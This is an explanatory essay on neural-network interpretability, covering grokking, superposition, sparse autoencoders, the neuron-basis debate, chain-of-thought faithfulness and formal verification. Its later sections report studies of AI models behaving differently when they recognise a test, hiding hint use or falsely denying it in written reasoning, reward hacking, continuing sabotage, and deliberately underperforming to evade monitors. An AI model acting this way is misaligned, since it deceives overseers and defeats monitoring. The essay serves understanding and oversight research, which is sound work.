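Their proofs assume small starting weights and mostly concern units that square their input, although experiments with ordinary ReLU units show the same patterns. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues, against earlier work, that training doesn't have to discover waves just because waves can represent modular addition, and tries to derive the waves from the training data.

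### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and found that they could add perfectly by different methods. Some used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock, and others used the Pizza, which works with the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 0 and 2 lies in the direction of 1. The point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, which is opposite 1. Both are on the line through 1 and 7, and so is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line nearest the midpoint. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, 10 and 4 add up to 2, and 11 and 5 add up to 4, but both pairs have their midpoint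 at the centre of the clock. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, so the networks combine several circles. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

The Clock needs multiplication, which attention provides, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found that networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as it increased. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

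These networks give the same answer on every possible input, so Zhong and colleagues had to examine the scores behind the answers to tell them apart. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had clearly circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later work. A complete explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another that performs the same task perfectly.

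The Clock and the Pizza may still be versions of one method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number below 12 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In one Pizza network, a group of units favours answers about four apart, and other groups with different spacings narrow down the choice. So whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

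The researchers also had advantages that most problems don't offer. Mathematicians already knew exact ways to do modular addition, so the researchers could recognise one in the network, and they could check all 12,769 inputs. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort.

### Does any of this apply to language models?

The circles also appear in language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion weights add ordinary numbers below 100. The models represent a number by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a line that tracks its size. A number's position on the circle of 10 depends on its last digit. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, they replaced the internal representation of a number with one calculated from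 this description. At its strongest, the replacement moved the answer about 86% as far as the real representation did.

They conclude that the models use a form of the Clock. But GPT-J gets only 80.5% of these sums right, and other researchers attribute such arithmetic to a collection of rules of thumb in individual units. The description also worked less well for multiplication and division. Finding a similar method in a trained model doesn't show that the model learned it by grokking.

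Delayed generalisation is harder to define for a language model, which usually sees most of its training text only about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined versions of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, saved at ten points in its training. They found that the loss on different groups of text levelled off at different times, with no single jump, and that scores on related test questions improved later.

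*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) objects that this study fine-tuned each version before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone. The researchers trained much smaller models and tested their grammar. For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on examples whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text than on other examples. The delay was longer than random divisions of the examples would produce. But phrases that appear in the text may simply be easier, and the models had probably met the same grammar in other phrases. The comparison also covers only the first 2,000 training steps, far from the thousandfold delay in the division table.

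Accuracy can also jump late without the model having learned a general method. For *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combine two of them, like asking when Barack's wife was born. The models fitted their training data after about 100,000 steps, but took a million to reliably answer questions involving facts they had never had to combine. Adding training questions that used those facts, both as the first fact and as the second, cut this to 300,000 steps, and the models still reached the final answer through the intermediate one ("Michelle"). With a different set of added questions, accuracy jumped late in the same way, but the models didn't go through the intermediate answer. Even the models that did couldn't use a newly learned fact as the second one without more training.

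*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that much longer training could help developers who are running out of human text, because a model might eventually grok a general solution from the data it already has. In the arithmetic experiments, however, each small cut in the data multiplied the training time, and with 20% of the table or less, Nanda and colleagues' networks had still not generalised after 40,000 passes.

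## Since 2020: reading the insides of large networks

Nanda and colleagues recognised the circles in their addition network because mathematicians already knew that way of adding. Nobody has a similar set of known methods for recognising a photograph or continuing a story, so people who study large networks usually start with individual hidden units, which they call neurons. They run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate a particular neuron most strongly.

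For some neurons this works well. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions neurons in image networks that respond to curves, to cars or to dogs' heads at a particular angle. Other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous one, in the image network Inception v1, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who sees a polysemantic neuron become active can't tell which of its causes is present, and so can't follow the computation through it.

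### Five features in two neurons

For a long time, the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

In a layer with two neurons, the activations on any input are two numbers, which we can draw as a point on a sheet of paper. A feature can be a direction on the paper, even one that doesn't line up with either neuron. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Directions at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a sheet of paper has room for only two of them.

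Five features can fit in two dimensions as arrows of length 1 spaced 72° apart. If one feature is present, the point sits at the tip of its arrow, and if two are present, their arrows add up. To read a feature back, the next layer measures how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. If only feature 1 is present, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with 0, as a ReLU unit does, removes this interference.

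| Features present | Readings for features 1 to 5 | After subtracting 0.31 and removing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The network fails in the last row, where features 1 and 3 are present but it detects only feature 2. Whether this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, a pair that clashes like this appears about once in 2,000 inputs, but clashes are very common if each feature occurs in half of inputs.

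Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this task and found the trade-off expected from the arithmetic. When features were common, a network with two dimensions represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. When features were rare, it stored more of them, even though they interfered with one another.

The first neuron, whose activation is the point's horizontal position, responds to feature 1 and, more weakly, to features 2 and 5. Taken alone, it looks polysemantic, although each feature has a definite direction. On this account, the cat-and-car neuron would be one coordinate of several unrelated directions, and studying it alone would be a mistake. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far their toy results extended to real networks.

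Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of features that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons. If two features are rotated 45° away from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features.

Bricken and colleagues found another cause of mixed neurons when they trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, but the neurons were still mixed. The researchers explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can predict the word after A with certainty but must split its prediction evenly among three words in the other situations, for an average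 loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, a method is needed to find them. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a longer list of features. Write *x* for the activations of a layer on one token. The autoencoder approximates them as

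*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …,

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction and each *f* is how active that feature is on this token. The autoencoder calculates each *f* from *x* with an ordinary ReLU unit, so it can't be negative. Training adjusts the directions and the ReLU units to reduce

(distance between *x* and its reconstruction)² + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …).

The second term is needed because a long list of directions can rebuild the same point in many ways. In the example with five arrows, the tip of arrow 1 can be written as 1 × arrow 1, or as 1.62 × arrow 2 plus 1.62 × arrow 5. Both are exact, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 3.24 for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the single feature. The method relies on features being rare, just as superposition does. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the description with the lowest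 penalty is 0.62 × arrow 2, so the autoencoder makes the same mistake as the network.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. During training, some features stopped responding to anything, so the researchers periodically reset them to match inputs that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly.

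They could not find a satisfactory metric for the quality of the result, so they had a person rate features and neurons on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12. This result persuaded many researchers to study features instead of neurons.

The scores measure how well a person can say what a feature responds to. Bricken and colleagues also wanted to know how each feature affects the model's output and how much of the layer's work the features together account for. They took no position on whether a model consists of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

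### Tracing one prompt

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, its online series of interpretability papers. The method is meant to show the steps a model takes on a single prompt, and Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers replaced the model's layers of neurons with a trained substitute made of sparse features. Where the substitute's output differed from the real layer's, they added an error term to make up the difference. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones, and removed the weak links to get a diagram small enough to read.

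In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram contained features for Dallas, for Texas, for naming a capital and for producing the word "Austin", with links from one to the next. To check that the model used the Texas step, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model produced "Sacramento". The same kind of test had confirmed the waves in the modular addition network, but this time it was applied to a model that people were using.

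However, the error terms are an unexplained part of the computation. The method also took as given which words each attention head drew on, so it couldn't show why the model had combined those words. Anthropic estimated that the diagrams gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. Even the successful diagrams showed only a fraction of what the model was doing, and a diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words took hours to understand.

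### Simple tools did better

In the same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to build the detector. They compared detectors built on autoencoder features with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, trained on labelled examples, and is about the simplest tool available. The probes did better, and the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

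In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked at several other uses, such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. These tests measure usefulness, and even an accurate description of a network might do worse than a detector trained for one job.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from 2026, tests whether autoencoders find the right features. Nobody knows the right features of a language model, so it used artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

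The example with five arrows shows how both can be true. Four directions at right angles, like the points of a compass, can be combined in non-negative amounts to rebuild every point on the sheet exactly. But at most one of those four directions can match one of the five arrows. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the network uses.

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced a broader change of direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on specific safety problems with whatever method was simplest. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and they regret judging progress by reconstruction error. They had reduced the error but could not say how small it needed to be or what a given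 improvement made possible.

They had also predicted that a detector built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than one built from raw activations, but for the most part it didn't.

They modelled the new approach on work at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers found one direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, without needing to explain the rest of the network. Misaligned behaviour then appeared at a rate of about 8%.

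One commenter on the post objected to the change, arguing that nobody could have predicted the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that choosing projects by their expected impact steers people away from deep discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team doesn't rule out that the more ambitious programme could succeed with more time and money.

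### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the fish's brain that apparently responded to the emotions in the pictures. The scan had measured so many points that some were bound to appear to respond by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI, in which a method finds an explanation in a network that has learned nothing. In its own demonstration, a language network with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and several patterns in its activations were statistically related to whether a review was positive. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty unrelated patterns will pass by chance, and a standard correction removes most of these.

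A correction doesn't help with the other half of the demonstration, in which a probe trained on the random network's activations could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. A random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different patterns of activation, and a probe can learn which pattern goes with which kind of review. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment that the network doesn't use. Finding sentiment with a probe in a *trained* network likewise doesn't show that the network uses it.

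Sparse autoencoders have this problem too. In a 2025 study, Heap and colleagues used them to find apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. One possible reason is that text already consists of many rare features, and a random network preserves much of that structure. In an older example, some saliency maps looked the same after researchers randomised the weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes also running every method on a randomised copy of the network, and counting only what the trained network adds. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

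It can't solve a second difficulty, which affects even experiments that switch parts of a network off. Suppose a model has two routes to the same answer and either is enough. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that both are irrelevant. A researcher who keeps only one route and finds that the model still works may call that route *the* explanation, although the other would pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper issue, because large networks contain a lot of duplication.

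### "Already clean"

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay claiming that the field had made a mistake at the start. He and Chris Olah had found the best-known evidence for superposition in 2019, and he now argues that they misread it.

The cat-and-car neuron is the simplest example. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports his new interpretation that the neuron detects a V shape shared by cats and the fronts of cars. If so, the neuron always detected a single feature, and people mistakenly described it by the objects in the pictures instead of by what those objects had in common.

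The evidence from 2019 was a circuit in the same network, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a spare combination of neurons, for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also says that it was the only such circuit he saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second one.

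He also retrained the network, keeping its size and training data the same but adding design changes that engineers had since made to image networks to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

This is good evidence about Inception v1. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated things, the shortage would have remained after the changes. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition suggests that the smallest networks should mix the most, but he found that their neurons covered broader categories instead, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

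Neurons in language models can have positive or negative activations, and each sign is called a "pole". A neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative can therefore count as two poles with one main job each. He estimates, in a preliminary analysis of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

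He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from neurons extending their range during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might have called it polysemantic.

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on the 90% figure. It depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be for a researcher to ignore it. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It seemed to have some unrelated functions too, until he noticed that it was often predicting "boat" as the next word. His tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. The example supports his view, but it also shows how much the count depends on the tool and on who decides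 what is related.

### Testing the neurons

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than their others, though the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

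AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given a description, other models could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Random text is an easy comparison because it seldom contains anything that would activate, for example, a neuron for Colorado.

In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, then substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description alone. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired.

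Two researchers at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons do to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely for two inputs that look unrelated, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An earlier automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

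Their companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind got much the same result with sparse autoencoders. However, neurons need no extra training, and they helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

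### The replies

According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found it interesting but saw no reason to change his general view of the field. Jacob Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internal computation that anyone understands at below 0.01%, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and says we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

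The most detailed reply concerns Goodfire's claim that only a few neurons matter at a time. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) notes that the figures came from one model and repeats the measurement on 23 open models. For each, the post gives the number of neurons that must stay on to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The table shows the four families of ordinary models, in which every token uses all the neurons.

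| Family | Weights, smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The *share* of neurons that a model needs does fall with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rises steeply. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when the count includes an expert that every token uses, which Goodfire's paper left untouched. The model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% in the paper.

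This doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate, because a neuron can have one clear function even when 286,000 neurons are at work. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure separately.

### From labels to computation

Even if every neuron had a correct label, someone would still have to work out what the neurons do together. A person reading one label a second would need more than three days to read the labels of all the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses to process a single token. XCON's engineers had only a few thousand rules, all readable, and the interactions between them still surprised people.

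A label also doesn't show how a neuron contributes to the model's answer, if it does at all. Suppose a model says that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and neurons for "Texas" and "capital" are active. The model may have worked out the state first and then its capital. Or it may have learned to go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", with the Texas neuron active only because Dallas is in Texas. The labels would be the same either way, so to find out which happened, a researcher has to trace the connections and then intervene, as Anthropic did when it swapped Texas for California.

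Goodfire's researchers know this, and do trace how earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output. So far they have shown that a description can predict a single neuron's behaviour, whereas Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding requires predictions about the network, or some control over it. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are closer than they look, because it is possible to know what most of the parts respond to and still know very little about the whole.

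Changing a fact stored in a model is difficult for a related reason. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. So the fact is readable in a sense, but unlike in MYCIN, there is no single place to correct it.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, goes back to what the field wanted in the first place, which was to explain unexpected behaviour in models and to anticipate it before it causes harm. The post praises Goodfire's work, but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their models, whose designs are secret. And a description that someone has checked on ordinary text may not cover what a neuron does in an unusual situation, which is where people most need the explanation.

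### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done the most to promote the full decomposition of networks, announced that its priorities had changed substantially over the past year. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at several levels of detail. Two of its main aims are to detect misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it has happened. The shift began well before the essay on clean neurons, so it shouldn't be read as a judgement on that work.

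One reason is that the team investigates incidents. It often needs to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of the situation triggered the action, and it can learn this from a partial reading of the activations, without mapping the whole network.

Another reason is that developers have relied on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which is easier to study than their internal workings, and this written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

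## Since 2022: networks that explain themselves in words and write readable programs

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer, much as a doctor could type WHY or HOW to MYCIN, and the model will reply in fluent English. MYCIN answered from a record of the rules it had run. A language model generates its explanation by predicting one token after another, as it does for any other text, so the explanation need not match the computation that produced the answer.

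When Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found that some features estimated the sum and others computed its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had probably learned that explanation from people's writing.

Reasoning that a model writes *before* its answer is more promising. Since 2022 developers have known that models solve harder problems if they first write out intermediate steps. These steps are called a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write them at length. Every new token depends on the text so far, so the written steps can influence the answer. But producing each token also takes a pass through all the network's layers, and none of that computation appears in the text.

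According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers mostly check whether a model's written steps are faithful to its actual reasoning by looking for behaviour that the steps don't explain. They can't easily read that reasoning from the network itself.

### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, the prompt began with several worked multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Such changes lowered the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

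In one question, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, the model wrote that the eighteen-yard box is part of football and answered that it was. When the bias favoured "implausible", the model wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

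Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Others put the answer in the question's metadata, or presented it as the result of unauthorised access to a computer system. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%.

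The researchers also trained models on questions where choosing a hinted wrong answer earned the full reward. The models learned to choose the hinted answer more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. The reward depended only on the answer, so training did not encourage the models to mention the hint.

Some explanations were false as well as incomplete. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), reasoning models have written that they saw no hints in a question when they had demonstrably used one.

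Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe, and yes again when asked whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine, with a reasonable-sounding argument each time. The arguments can't both be right, and a tendency to say yes may explain the answers better than either argument does. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for such contradictions in standard test questions. Models that write long reasoning were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

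### Changing the reasoning

Researchers can also alter the written steps to test whether an answer depends on them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it.

Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 eggs and sells ten eggs. The model writes that there were 36 eggs, then answers 26. A researcher changes the 36 to 38 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 28, it was using the written number. If it still answers 26, either it got the answer some other way or it corrected the mistake without saying so.

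*Lie to Me* reviews research suggesting that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model. A model may rely on its written steps for long calculations but hardly at all for easy questions, so a good result on one kind of task is little help in judging another.

### Why written reasoning is still informative

The hint experiments are demanding because they count reasoning as unfaithful if it leaves out one particular influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an option it would otherwise have ignored, and the model might then give a true but incomplete account of how it chose its answer.

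The case for trusting a model's written reasoning is stronger on difficult tasks. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to produce a token. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to store intermediate results somewhere, and the text is the obvious place. The models in Anthropic's study could copy an answer, which takes no written steps. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR repeated the hint experiments with hints that were too complicated to use without working them out, and the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hint.

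This matters for safety because harmful plans often take many steps. A developer can catch a model sabotaging its work if the model's reasoning contains enough to reveal the sabotage, even if it doesn't fully account for every decision. Researchers call this property monitorability. *Lie to Me* distinguishes it from faithfulness, because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors.

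Many reasoning models write private "thinking" before a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a divergence between the two in open-weight models, and *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the thinking may be more faithful than the visible answer. A user who sees only the answer may therefore get a worse explanation than a developer who also reads the thinking.

### What changed in 2026

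The argument from difficulty covers fewer tasks as models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 learn to do more without writing out their steps. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a forum post, reports signs of another problem in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested what models did when they took over a task in which small acts of sabotage against research had already occurred. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its actions were much more likely than those of other Claude models to conflict with its written reasoning.

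OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the drop in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Astra is better able to control what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation as reporting lower monitorability "across most output token lengths".

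OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning, which would fit the argument from difficulty. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the models' reasoning, Astra could have received fewer partly because its reasoning reveals less.

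### A program anyone can check

People can use a program that a model writes without trusting the model's explanations. The program's text determines what the computer does, just as MYCIN's rules did, so people can run and test it even if they don't know why the model wrote it that way.

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, used a language model to search for such programs. One problem they tried it on resembles the card game Set. Every card has several properties, such as colour and shape, each with three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every property, their values are all the same or all different. The goal is to collect as many cards as possible without including a set.

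With eight properties there are 3⁸ = 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection had 496. The researchers wrote a short program that considered the cards in order of priority and kept each one that didn't complete a set with two cards it had already kept. The language model wrote only the function that gave each card its priority. The computer ran the program with each function and counted the cards kept, and the best functions went into later prompts as examples to improve on. One function produced a collection of 512 cards.

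Checking this result takes no knowledge of language models, and the check is equally valid whether the model understood the problem or made a lucky guess. Any two cards have exactly one third card that completes a set with them. If their values for a property are 0 and 1, the third card must have a 2, and if both are 1, it must have a 1. A collection of 512 cards contains 130,816 pairs, so a computer can quickly confirm that none of the third cards is in the collection.

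The researchers also noticed an unexpected symmetry when they read a program for a related problem. They got a better result by restricting the search to solutions with that symmetry. They could not have done this with a network that output only the cards.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Most software has no score as simple as a number of cards. Developers usually test it on examples. As with a neural network, an attacker can choose an input that the tests missed, but a formal proof can cover every input.

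Suppose a program reads the item at position *i* in a list of ten, with positions numbered from 0 to 9. If a user enters 12 for *i*, the program may read memory that belongs to something else, which is a common kind of security flaw. To prevent this, a programmer adds a test that stops the program unless *i* is between 0 and 9. The proof that this works is short. The program reads the list only after the test succeeds, so *i* is between 0 and 9, and every position from 0 to 9 is in the list. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

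Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote proofs of this kind for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work started from fuzz tests, which run software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests and show that the programs finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

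The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per test. No person will read all of that, or needs to. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine closely, and trust in the proofs rests largely on it.

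It also depends on the statement that Claude proved. A compression library that always returned an empty file would never crash, so it could pass this kind of proof and still be useless. The proofs also assume a particular model of the processor and operating system, and a real machine might behave differently. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. People still have to read and understand the specification, as they once had to read MYCIN's rules.

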